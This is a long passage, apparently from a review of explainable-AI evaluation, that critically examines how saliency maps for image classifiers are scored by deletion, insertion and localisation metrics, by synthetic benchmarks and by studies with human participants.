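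Even the coarse result does not hold in every study. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also combined both removal orders, and they found that Grad-CAM did far worse than the pixel-level methods when pixels were blurred. Grad-CAM led under zero masking, which they attributed to artificial edges, but in the tests by Hsieh and colleagues it also led with two fills that avoid such edges. The studies used different networks and prepared the maps differently. Hsieh and colleagues discarded the sign of image attributions when they combined the colour channels, while Oliva and Lago-Fernández kept the sign and ranked each channel separately. Either difference could affect the pixel-level methods.

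No published comparison seems to rank the same set of maps with all of ROAR, ROAD, SRG, F-Fidelity, FUD and AIM. For now, a lead that holds across several fills and both removal orders is better evidence than a lead under one setting. When two methods score close together, or swap ranks as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients do here, the deletion score alone can't establish which map is more faithful.

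## Tests with maps and images whose correct score is known

When a map of an ordinary photograph gets a surprising score, either the map or the metric may be at fault. To tell which, researchers can score maps that contain no information about the model and so should do badly, or build images in which they know which region matters.

### A random map and a central blob

Danese and colleagues scored two control maps alongside 13 perturbation-based methods, including their own, WaFR. The random map ranks the pixels in random order. The centre map is a Gaussian centred on the image, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's side. The table gives the scores of both controls and some of the methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, computed with the released RISE code. KernelSHAP and PartitionSHAP estimate Shapley-type values for regions of the image.

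| Map | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.557 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 |
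| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |

On VGG16, the random map has a better deletion score than 11 of the 13 methods. On ResNet-50, it beats four of them. A random order contains no information about what either network uses, so its low area under the deletion curve probably reflects the damage that scattered holes do to a picture. On insertion, the random map comes last on both networks.

The random map's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.200 on ResNet-50 and 0.149 on VGG16, rather than zero. Hama and colleagues proved that this difference averages zero for a random order only if both tests use the same replacement image, and RISE uses blur for one test and zeros for the other. A method that scores 0.20 on this ResNet-50 therefore does no better than a random map. One of the 13 methods, h-Shap, scores 0.181, slightly below the random map.

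The centre map does worse than the random map on deletion but much better on insertion and localisation. On 247 ImageNet photographs with object outlines, excluding those whose box fills more than half the picture, it has an EPG of 0.500. This is slightly higher than the 0.486 of Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50, even though the centre map ignores the photograph. Without this comparison, 0.486 might be read as fairly good localisation. GridPG removes the centre map's advantage, and both controls score exactly 0.250 in a two-by-two grid.

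A method can also score better than chance on one kind of test and worse than chance on the other. On the Real-IAD photographs of industrial parts, LIME has an EPG of 0.093, about three times the random map's 0.029. But its deletion score, where lower is better, is 1.130, compared with 0.927 for the random map. Danese and colleagues set the intact image's score to 1 for this test, so an average above 1 means that removing LIME's top pixels often made the classifier more confident that the part was defective. This may be because a grey hole in a picture of an electrical component itself looks like a defect.

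They found a similar conflict on photographs of lymph-node tissue with outlined tumours. Sobol, which measures how much of the output's variance each region causes, ranked tumour pixels above nearby pixels better than any other perturbation-based method, with an AUROC of 0.752. On deletion, it scored 0.896, nearly the same as the random map's 0.899. The controls don't show which score is right, because the classifier may rely on tissue outside the outline, or greying out the tumour may be a poor way to remove it.

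### Taking the background out of a RISE map

On Real-IAD, RISE has an AUROC of 0.959 but a near-random EPG of 0.031, probably because its maps have a constant background. The defects are tiny, so nearly all of this background lies outside the box. If the part of the map above the background had an EPG of 0.50 on its own, an overall EPG of 0.031 would mean that this part held only about 0.4% of the map's energy.

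Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the EPG depends on where a method puts zero. They therefore recomputed it after keeping only the highest pixels of each map and setting the rest to zero. This gives a check on the explanation, because it removes most of the background:

| Pixels kept | RISE | Occlusion | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.031 | 0.298 | 0.029 |
| Top 10% | 0.191 | 0.299 | 0.029 |
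| Top 5% | 0.277 | 0.306 | 0.029 |
| Top 1% | 0.515 | 0.327 | 0.028 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.029 |

Keeping only the top-valued pixels raises RISE's score 25-fold without changing the order of those pixels. Occlusion's score hardly changes, since Occlusion already gives irrelevant regions values near zero. However, someone has to choose what share of pixels to keep, and the choice affects the ranking. Occlusion leads when the top 5% are kept, but RISE leads when the top 1% are kept.

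WaFR's EPG score benefits from where the method sets zero. WaFR gives positive values only to the small regions that its search selects and negative values to everything else, and the EPG clips negative values to zero. When Danese and colleagues kept the signed values outside those regions, WaFR's EPG on Real-IAD fell from 0.895 to 0.865, though it still ranked first.

Another repair is to replace each pixel's value by its rank before computing the EPG. The lowest pixel gets a value near 0, the highest gets 1, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. Any constant background disappears. If the box covers a fraction $\beta$ of a large image, the result is

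$$\mathrm{EPG}_{\text{rank}} = \beta^2 + 2\beta(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{AUROC}$$

where the AUROC compares the pixels in the box with all the pixels outside it. A random order has an AUROC of 0.5 and scores $\beta$, like a uniform map. A perfect order scores $2\beta - \beta^2$, which is less than twice as much.

For a box that covers 2.9% of the image, the random score is 0.029 and the best possible score is 0.057. A map with an AUROC of 0.96 would get 0.055. Rank-normalising therefore moves a good RISE-like map from the bottom of the scale to nearly the top, but it leaves a gap of only 0.028 between the random and best scores, which is why differences between methods can be so small. On VisA, another collection of industrial photographs, Danese and colleagues report that no method beats WaFR by more than 0.001 on this version of the score.

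The formula also shows that, for a given box, the rank-normalised EPG contains exactly the same information as the AUROC, so it no longer measures how much of the attribution a method concentrates on the object. Publishing the AUROC directly would be clearer. The published AUROC of 0.959 is calculated slightly differently from the one in the formula, because Danese and colleagues compare the defect only with pixels in a window around it. A map could score well on this version and still rank some distant background highly.

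### A half-dimmed photograph that looks like a good explanation

Domeniconi and colleagues built control maps to produce misleading values on particular scores. One of them, HalfCAM, sets every pixel to 0.5 except one at 0 and another at 1. They also used a map of uniform random values and a map of ones with a single zero. They tested all three maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks.

HalfCAM gets a misleadingly good result on Average Drop, a popular perturbation score that multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. Multiplying by HalfCAM only dims the photograph, and a classifier can often still recognise a dimmed boat. The drop in confidence is then small, which is supposed to mean that the map highlights everything that matters.

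The composite score ADCC was meant to prevent this. It takes the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the drop, one minus the map's average value (its "complexity"), and the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image (its "coherency"). Suppose HalfCAM loses 10% of the confidence. Its average value is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if the two special pixels stay in place, because the map never changes. The result is

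$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{1}} \approx 0.73$$

Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the drop with a ROAD score, the difference between the results of the two removal orders, and called the new composite ARCC. All but two of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so both orders remove more or less arbitrary pixels and the difference should be close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, the same calculation gives 0.06 instead of 0.73. In their experiment, ROAD and ARCC were low for all three trivial maps, while HalfCAM's values on Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

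This is evidence against one way of perturbing an image, not against removal tests in general, since ROAD is also a removal test. Domeniconi and colleagues tested neither plain deletion AUC nor the EPG on these maps, but we can work out how HalfCAM would behave from the formulas for both metrics. Its EPG would be almost exactly the box's share of the image, which can be high for a large object. Its deletion curve would depend on how the software orders tied pixels.

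### Maps trained to win the insertion and deletion tests

A control map shows what score comes for free. It is also possible to find out how high a score can go when somebody aims for it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce maps with the best possible area under these curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that turns the classifier's internal features into a map. Training repeats five steps:

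1. Compute a map for a training image.
2. Choose a random number $k$ between 1 and the number of pixels.
3. Keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, after adding some noise to the ranking, and replace the others with zeros, blur or noise.
4. Run the classifier on the result and record the probability of the original class.
5. Adjust the second network to raise that probability.

The insertion area is the average of this probability over all values of $k$, so a single classifier run with a random $k$ gives an estimate of the whole area. Choosing the top $k$ pixels is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the noise and a smooth approximation in the backward pass together provide one for the optimiser.

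Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over four classifiers, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues did not test a random map. Danese and colleagues did, and it scored 0.15 to 0.20 on the same measure, so a random map might have scored much of the plain gradient's 0.294.

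Møller and colleagues defend optimising the score directly. They argue that this is a principled way to get good maps if the curves measure something desirable, and that many established methods already search for small regions that preserve the prediction. It is likewise accepted practice to train a classifier for accuracy and then report its accuracy on new images. To guard against exploiting one setting, Møller and colleagues varied the replacement values and the number of pixels during training, and then ran several other checks.

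The defence is sound if the user wants the score itself. Someone who wants the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction, for example, should use a method like this. But most people use the score as evidence that a map shows what the classifier relied on in the intact photograph. A high score is good evidence of this only if maps that miss the relevant pixels rarely get one. Optimisation can find rankings that score high by exploiting a weakness of the test, so a high score is weaker evidence when the map was optimised for it.

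The other checks help to different degrees. On a ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three replacement values:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues used these same three kinds of replacement in training, so the table gives little evidence about other kinds. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE also shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur.

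A more independent check is to measure how much of an image must be deleted before the classifier changes its answer. For ResNet-50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. For ConvNeXt, it took 21.2% and 43.8%. Ra-NEM's training rewarded top-ranked pixels only for being enough to preserve the answer, so it counts in the method's favour that deleting them also changes the answer quickly. However, this test again replaced deleted pixels with zeros.

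Møller and colleagues also randomised the classifier's weights and found that the maps changed almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between old and new maps. They conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the model works and has not simply learned to outline objects. This doesn't follow, because the second network reads the classifier's internal features, which randomising the weights scrambles. A network that had learned to outline objects from those features would fail in the same way.

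A single ranking may also be unable to represent the best set of regions at every size. Suppose the water alone gives a "boat" probability of 0.6, and the hull or the sail alone gives 0.1. The hull and sail together give 0.9, and the water with either of them still gives 0.6. The best single region is the water, but the best pair is the hull and sail. Over the first two steps, the order water, hull, sail gives 0.6 and 0.6, while the order hull, sail, water gives 0.1 and 0.9. The first order has the larger area under the probability curve, so an optimiser selects it, and the resulting ranking does not show the best pair.

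The proof that the optimal ranking contains the best set of every size assumes that this never happens. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is "arguably unrealistic" for many models, but argue that everyone who publishes a single heatmap implicitly makes the same assumption.

### The same answer by another route

Insertion checks only whether the classifier gives the original answer again, not how it reaches that answer, and better optimisation can't fix this. Work on pathway rerouting, first posted in September 2025, found that a map can get a high insertion score while the network reaches the answer through a different internal computation.

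For example, a classifier might recognise the intact lake photograph by features that respond to the hull. When only the mast and its ropes are visible on a blurred background, features that respond to thin crossing lines might produce the same "boat" probability. An insertion test then gives the map the maximum score for ranking the mast first, even though those features may have contributed very little in the intact photograph.

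Whether the map is correct depends on what it is claimed to show, as Shanklin and colleagues argue for other criteria. The map correctly shows that the mast and ropes are enough for the label, but it is misleading about why the classifier labelled the intact photograph as a boat. Testing a larger area or a different replacement value cannot establish that reason, because two different computations can produce the same probability. A researcher has to compare the network's internal activity on the intact and partial images.

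### A target hidden among distractors

The remaining tests start from the image instead of the map. Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard pattern among squares with other textures on a random background. They used a scene only if the network's output was correct both with and without the target and its logit differed by at least 1 between the two versions. Unlike an annotator's box around a boat, this check confirms that the target affects the output.

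The scores below are for scenes of 512 by 512 pixels, with about 175 classifier runs per map. They come from the published scores for WaFR and the published differences between WaFR and the other methods. HiPe, like WaFR, searches large regions first and then smaller ones.

| Method | Highest pixel on the target | EPG |
|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| HiPe | 0.999 | 0.121 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.011 |
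| Occlusion | 0.466 | 0.384 |
| LIME | 0.346 | 0.057 |
| HSIC | 0.324 | 0.104 |

RISE has the lowest EPG in the table, although it points at the correct square in almost every scene. Occlusion has the second highest EPG but misses the target in more than half of the scenes. The classifier's use of the background cannot explain the low EPG of RISE here, so it must come from how the map distributes its values. Despite its lower EPG, RISE is much better than Occlusion for finding where the evidence is.

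The correct answer is less clear when a scene contains several copies of the target, because if one copy is enough to determine the model's output, removing another doesn't change it. In scenes with two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap, Occlusion and RISE each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. A map that puts all its value on one of two copies still has an EPG of 1, but it gets a worse score under most-relevant-first deletion for omitting the other copy.

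The same ambiguity arises in practice with an object detector for aerial photographs. Danese and colleagues explained the detector's highest score for a class, which comes from a single patch of the photograph. The gradient is zero outside that patch, so Integrated Gradients marks one object and leaves all others at zero. Its highest pixel lay on an object in 80% of 20 photographs, more often than for any other method, but its AUROC over all objects of the class was 0.494, no better than chance. The map correctly shows which patch set the score but omits other objects that could have set it.

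### Shapes on pages from *Where's Wally?*

Domeniconi and colleagues used a more varied background. They placed filled or hollow circles, squares and triangles on pages from the *Where's Wally?* picture books (*Where's Waldo?* in America). Unlike on ImageNet, the background can't help the networks identify the class, because all six classes share the same backgrounds. The networks still reach about 99% accuracy.

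They used cosine similarity to compare maps from ten attribution methods with the shapes' outlines, then checked which metrics agreed best with those similarities. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest, which supports removing pixels in both orders over multiplying the image by the map. ARCC's lead over ROAD is harder to interpret because ARCC rewards maps with a low average value. Many of the shapes are very small, so a preference for compact maps helps on this dataset but may not help elsewhere.

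Knowing that the background doesn't predict the class also doesn't fully determine the correct map. A network can distinguish a triangle from a square by its corners, so a faithful map might leave the sides blank. The empty middle of a hollow square is background, but it distinguishes the shape from a filled square. In both cases, a map could lose points for correctly showing what the network uses.

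Cosine similarity and the EPG also treat coverage differently. If a shape has 100 pixels and a map puts all its value on one of them, the map's EPG is 1, but its cosine similarity to the full shape is only $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. A metric that agrees well with this benchmark therefore may not agree with the EPG.

### Cells that cannot affect the output

An ordinary grid test cannot rule out that the classifier also uses the other photographs in the grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele ruled this out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), which they extended in 2024. In their DiFull setting, they disconnect the network so that each class output receives information from only one cell. Any attribution to the other cells is therefore wrong.

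Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients get perfect DiFull scores because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero, so all their attribution falls in the correct cell. This would be true even if their maps were pure noise within that cell, so a perfect score is little evidence of the methods' quality.

Grad-CAM can fail. It averages the gradient over the whole feature map to get one weight per feature, and then applies that weight everywhere:

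$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the response of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. Suppose the same photograph of a boat appears in two of four cells, and the "boat" output is connected only to the first. The features respond equally to both boats, so Grad-CAM highlights both equally. If these features respond to nothing in the other two cells, Grad-CAM scores 0.5 instead of 1. The lower score reflects a real error, because the second boat cannot influence the output.

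RISE again scores low because of the constant background. If the pixels in the disconnected cells have a value of 0.30 and those in the correct cell 0.40, the score is 0.40/1.30, or 0.31. Every pixel in the correct cell has a higher value than any pixel outside it, but the score is close to the 0.25 of a uniform map. On ordinary grids, Danese and colleagues measured 0.280 for RISE.

Deletion correctly scores the RISE map better than the Grad-CAM map. With two identical boats, half of the first pixels deleted under the Grad-CAM map have no effect, so the curve falls about half as fast as under the RISE map, where all the first pixels come from the correct cell. Holes in the disconnected cells can't affect the prediction, so random deletion orders lose part of the advantage they have on ordinary photographs. Inside the correct cell, the choice of replacement value matters as much as before.

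DiFull tests whether a method can highlight irrelevant pixels. If a method fails, that is a good reason for caution when using it on photographs, but passing is less informative about how it will perform there. The test uses a disconnected network instead of the one people want to explain, and in an ordinary network every pixel can usually affect every output to some degree.

### Questions about a scene and birds with removable parts

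CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues built from computer-generated scenes, keeps the network fixed and changes the question. The network takes an image of a few simple solids and answers a question about them, such as what colour the small cube is. The correct region is the outline of the object the question is about, so a question about a different object in the same image has a different correct region. A central blob, or a map that highlights every object, can't match both regions, though it could get a high EPG on a photograph with one large object.

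CLEVR-XAI uses two scores: relevance mass accuracy, which is similar to EPG, and relevance rank accuracy, which depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. Reporting both helps with maps like those of RISE, where a constant background lowers the first score and leaves the second unchanged. Both scores still assume that the network relies only on what is inside the object's outline. To find "the small cube", a network may have to check that the other cube is large, so a faithful map could give some attribution to an object outside the outline.

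*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, relies less on such assumptions. The dataset consists of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and feet. A researcher can render the same scene without the beak and measure how the model's output changes. This is a deletion test on parts instead of pixels, and the computer draws whatever lies behind the removed part instead of leaving a grey patch.

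Domeniconi and colleagues summarise the FunnyBirds score as an average of three things: whether a map captures the parts the classifier needs, whether the importance it gives each part correlates with the measured change in output, and whether it highlights the right parts when the explained class changes. In their experiments, ARCC and ROAD agreed with this score about equally well, and Average Drop agreed least.

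That result is some of the best support for removal tests, because the benchmark measures what the network responds to instead of assuming it. It supports ROAD in particular and doesn't extend to most-relevant-first deletion with grey or black pixels. Some agreement was also likely because both procedures remove something and measure the change in output. The benchmark can't be used on real photographs, because nobody can redraw the scene without the beak, and its part-level score can't show whether a map is right about details within the beak.

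### A cue outside the object

In all the images so far, the evidence is on the object, so a correct map also localises the object well. A planted cue can separate the evidence from the object. Suppose a researcher adds a small mark to the corner of some photographs and trains a classifier to detect it. If boats and cars are equally common in photographs with and without the mark, the object does not help predict the label, so a correct map highlights the corner.

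Suppose the mark covers 2% of the picture and the boat's box covers 30%, with no overlap. A correct map has an EPG of 0, a uniform map has 0.30, and a map that wrongly highlights the boat might have 0.90. The EPG therefore ranks the three maps in reverse order of faithfulness. Drawing the box around the mark would correct the ranking, but this requires already knowing that the model relies on the mark.

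Deletion can rank the maps correctly without that knowledge. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.95 with the mark and 0.50 without it. Deleting pixels in the order given by the correct map removes the mark in the first 2% of the curve, which gives an area of about 0.50. A map that ranks the boat first and the corner last gets about 0.95. The result still depends on the replacement value, because a grey square in the corner might look like another mark.

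A network may not use a cue that was planted for it. If boats and marks always appeared together in training, the network could learn either or both, and the correct EPG would be unknown. The horse classifier of Lapuschkin and colleagues comes closer to a known answer, because its prediction followed the copyright watermark in their editing tests. The Waterbirds networks of Rao and colleagues are a less clear case. Before any training on localisation, the B-cos network relied heavily on the background, but probably not on the background alone. A faithful map of that network should have an EPG between 0 and 1, but accuracy figures don't show where in that range.

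## Studies with people

A saliency map can score well on deletion or the EPG and still not help the person who looks at it. Researchers test whether maps help by giving them to people and measuring how well those people perform a task. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 such studies, found that maps more often made no difference to performance than improved it, and sometimes made it worse. People who saw a map tended to assume that the classifier was right, even when it was wrong or uncertain.

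Testing whether maps with better scores help people more requires scoring the maps automatically as well as trying them with people. Three studies from 2021 did both, each with a different task.

### Deciding whether a label is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Each person judged 30 test images and saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of four aids:

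- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for small regions that keep the class score high
- a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without consulting the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that most resemble the photograph, according to the classifier's own features.

About half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, altered to make it fail. The table gives the average accuracy per person:

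| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the salient-object detector, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people who saw EP maps or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's confidence. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's score on dogs.

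Heatmaps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in ImageNet. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence did about 4 points better than that, and people with heatmaps did 6 to 8 points better. But the salient-object maps also produced a gain in the 6-to-8-point range, so information about the classifier can't explain all of the gain from heatmaps.

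Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people did better on images whose maps localised the object well. They measured localisation with the original pointing game, IoU, and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for EP on both datasets.

These correlations are probably lower than the true ones, because only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so an image's measured accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true accuracies averaged 89%, as they did for Grad-CAM on correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect correlation would be measured as about 0.43, and a true correlation of 0.5 as about 0.22.

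The analysis also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". A map that made people more likely to agree with any label would look helpful on such images. EP maps seem to have had this effect with dog images. Compared with the classifier's confidence alone, they raised people's accuracy on correct labels from 75.1% to 79.0% but lowered it on wrong labels from 41.7% to 32.5%. The correlations therefore can't show whether good localisation helps people catch mistakes. They also compare images within one method, so they don't show whether a method with a higher average score helps people more.

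A follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers found a difference in the same direction as the main ImageNet result. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar training images. This difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all 330 answers were independent.

### Learning to predict a classifier

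Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested deletion scores more directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed results from the 723 who passed the screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images, shown without maps. Each person did this three times, with one kind of map throughout.

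Hiding the maps during the test matters because people could otherwise infer the class from the position of the highlighted pixels, as a network can when it is retrained on masked images.

After $K$ training images, the usefulness of a method is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

For instance, Grad-CAM users reached 77.6% in the first round of one experiment, compared with 55.7% without maps, a ratio of 1.39. The table shows the combined score for all three rounds. The control map marks visually conspicuous regions without using the classifier.

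| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped participants with the husky classifier, which relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. A map that reveals this reliance localises the husky badly, as with the boat classifier that relied on water. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves, where the classifier seemed to use fine details such as veins and edges. No method helped with the ImageNet foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method is the one whose maps are as coarse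 or as detailed as the evidence the classifier uses.

Colin and colleagues also plotted usefulness against deletion scores and found no pattern that could explain the failure on foxes. In the other two experiments, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and µFidelity predicted usefulness no better. µFidelity measures how well attribution values predict the drop in the model's score when random groups of pixels are removed.

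Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores are poor predictors of usefulness and may be negatively related to it. The data support the first claim better than the second. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, and each experiment compares only six methods. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship in either direction could easily go undetected.

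They offer another explanation for the failure on foxes, which is that a map shows where the evidence is but not which property of it the classifier uses. When the ears are highlighted, people can't tell whether their shape, size or colour matters. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. They suggest that maps stop helping above some level of similarity. However, the highlighted leaf regions for Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above every value for foxes, and those maps did help people, so similarity may matter but can't be the whole explanation.

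### Replacing the classifier with a person

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran what amounts to an insertion test on people. They showed 62 participants only the highest-ranked pixels of photographs of happy and angry faces, from 5% of the image up to 60%. At each of ten steps, participants named the emotion or answered that they didn't know. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the partial images to the classifier.

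People recognised the emotion most accurately with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Rankings based on the classifier's accuracy and loss were unstable, and the plain gradient came first at some steps.

The paper compares three methods and reports no correlation coefficient, although its full title says that the two kinds of metric "Are Not Correlated". Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six. Each participant also seems to have seen the same ten faces under all three methods, and may have remembered a face from an earlier round.

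More importantly, participants named the emotion in the photograph instead of predicting the classifier's answer. A map that outlined the eyes and mouth without using the classifier at all could do very well on this task. The experiment therefore measures how recognisable the selected pixels are, not how much people learn from them about the classifier.

### Questions that neither score asks

A map may also fail to help because it answers a different question from the one the user has in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify questions by whether they name an alternative and by how broad the class is:

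| | One class | A group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| With an alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Some questions combine the two levels, such as why the classifier chose a husky over all other dogs.

Deletion normally tracks the probability of only one class, so it can test whether a map explains "Why a husky?" but not "Why a husky rather than a shih-tzu?". Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for "husky" and 0.10 for "shih-tzu". Deleting the dog's body lowers these to 0.21 and 0.03, so "husky" remains seven times as likely as "shih-tzu". Deleting the face instead changes them to 0.21 and 0.50. Only the face explains why the classifier ranked "husky" above "shih-tzu", but deletion can't distinguish a map that highlights the face from one that highlights the body, because the "husky"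 probability falls equally in both cases. The EPG can't distinguish them either, because both regions lie inside the dog's box.

Elisha and colleagues propose four deletion scores for these questions. For one, they delete the pixels that a map ranks highest as evidence for class B over class A, then measure how far A's probability exceeds B's. The other three replace one or both classes with groups. For example, one measures how much the average probability of all car classes falls.

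The new scores ranked a method called Iterated Integrated Attributions first on ImageNet, COCO and VOC. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop that method. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, all four new scores ranked the five attribution methods in the same order, which correlated at 0.8 with the ranking by ordinary deletion. Although the new scores measure different things, they hardly changed which methods looked good.

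Some of the numbers also need checking. Each group contains at least five classes, so the average of their softmax probabilities can't exceed 20%, but the published score for "Why a dog?" questions is around 46 for several models. If the scores are percentages, as the deletion scores in the same paper seem to be, the code may add the probabilities instead of averaging them. The study also had no participants, so it doesn't show which questions people ask or whether a map made for a particular question helps them answer it.

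### Why usefulness and faithfulness can differ

Faithfulness depends on how a map relates to the model, while usefulness also depends on the person and the task. Colin and colleagues give the example of a list of all the model's parameters, which describes the model completely but which nobody could use to predict its next answer. Conversely, a simplified explanation may be easy to understand but wrong about the model.

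Dembinsky and colleagues regard studies with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help, but people's approval can't replace a faithfulness test. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias, where people accept a map because it highlights the object they would have looked at themselves.

A weak correlation with usefulness is thus no proof that deletion fails to measure faithfulness. Suppose a deletion score $D$ is related to usefulness $U$ only through true faithfulness $F$, and all the relationships are linear. Then

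$$\rho_{DU} = \rho_{DF}\,\rho_{FU}$$

where $\rho$ stands for a correlation. An observed correlation of 0.2 could mean that deletion measures faithfulness well (0.8) but faithfulness matters little to users (0.25). It could equally mean that faithfulness matters a great deal (0.8) but deletion measures it badly (0.25). The studies with people can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows the true faithfulness of the maps.

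The weak correlations undermine the claim that a map with a better deletion score will help people understand a classifier or catch its mistakes. Developers who use deletion scores to choose a heatmap for doctors or drivers are relying on a link that was not found in these experiments.

This criticism applies more strongly to localisation scores. The EPG formula doesn't include the model, so one of the main reasons to value a high EPG is that people might find object-centred maps easier to use. The correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found for similar scores give this idea little support, though none of the three studies tested the EPG itself.

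The results may also not carry over to other users and datasets. Most participants were laypeople working online for a few minutes to an hour, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may need different maps. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the dataset matters for a related kind of explanation, which shows how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. Diversity, one of the seven metrics tested, correlated positively with several of people's ratings on one dataset and negatively on another. However, people were rating the quality of the explanations, and the ratings don't measure how well they performed a task.

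*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes ranking many attribution methods by how accurately people predict the network's behavior with their help, and comparing this ranking with those from automatic scores. With 20 methods instead of six, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, so testing 20 methods would cost around $1,000 per scenario.
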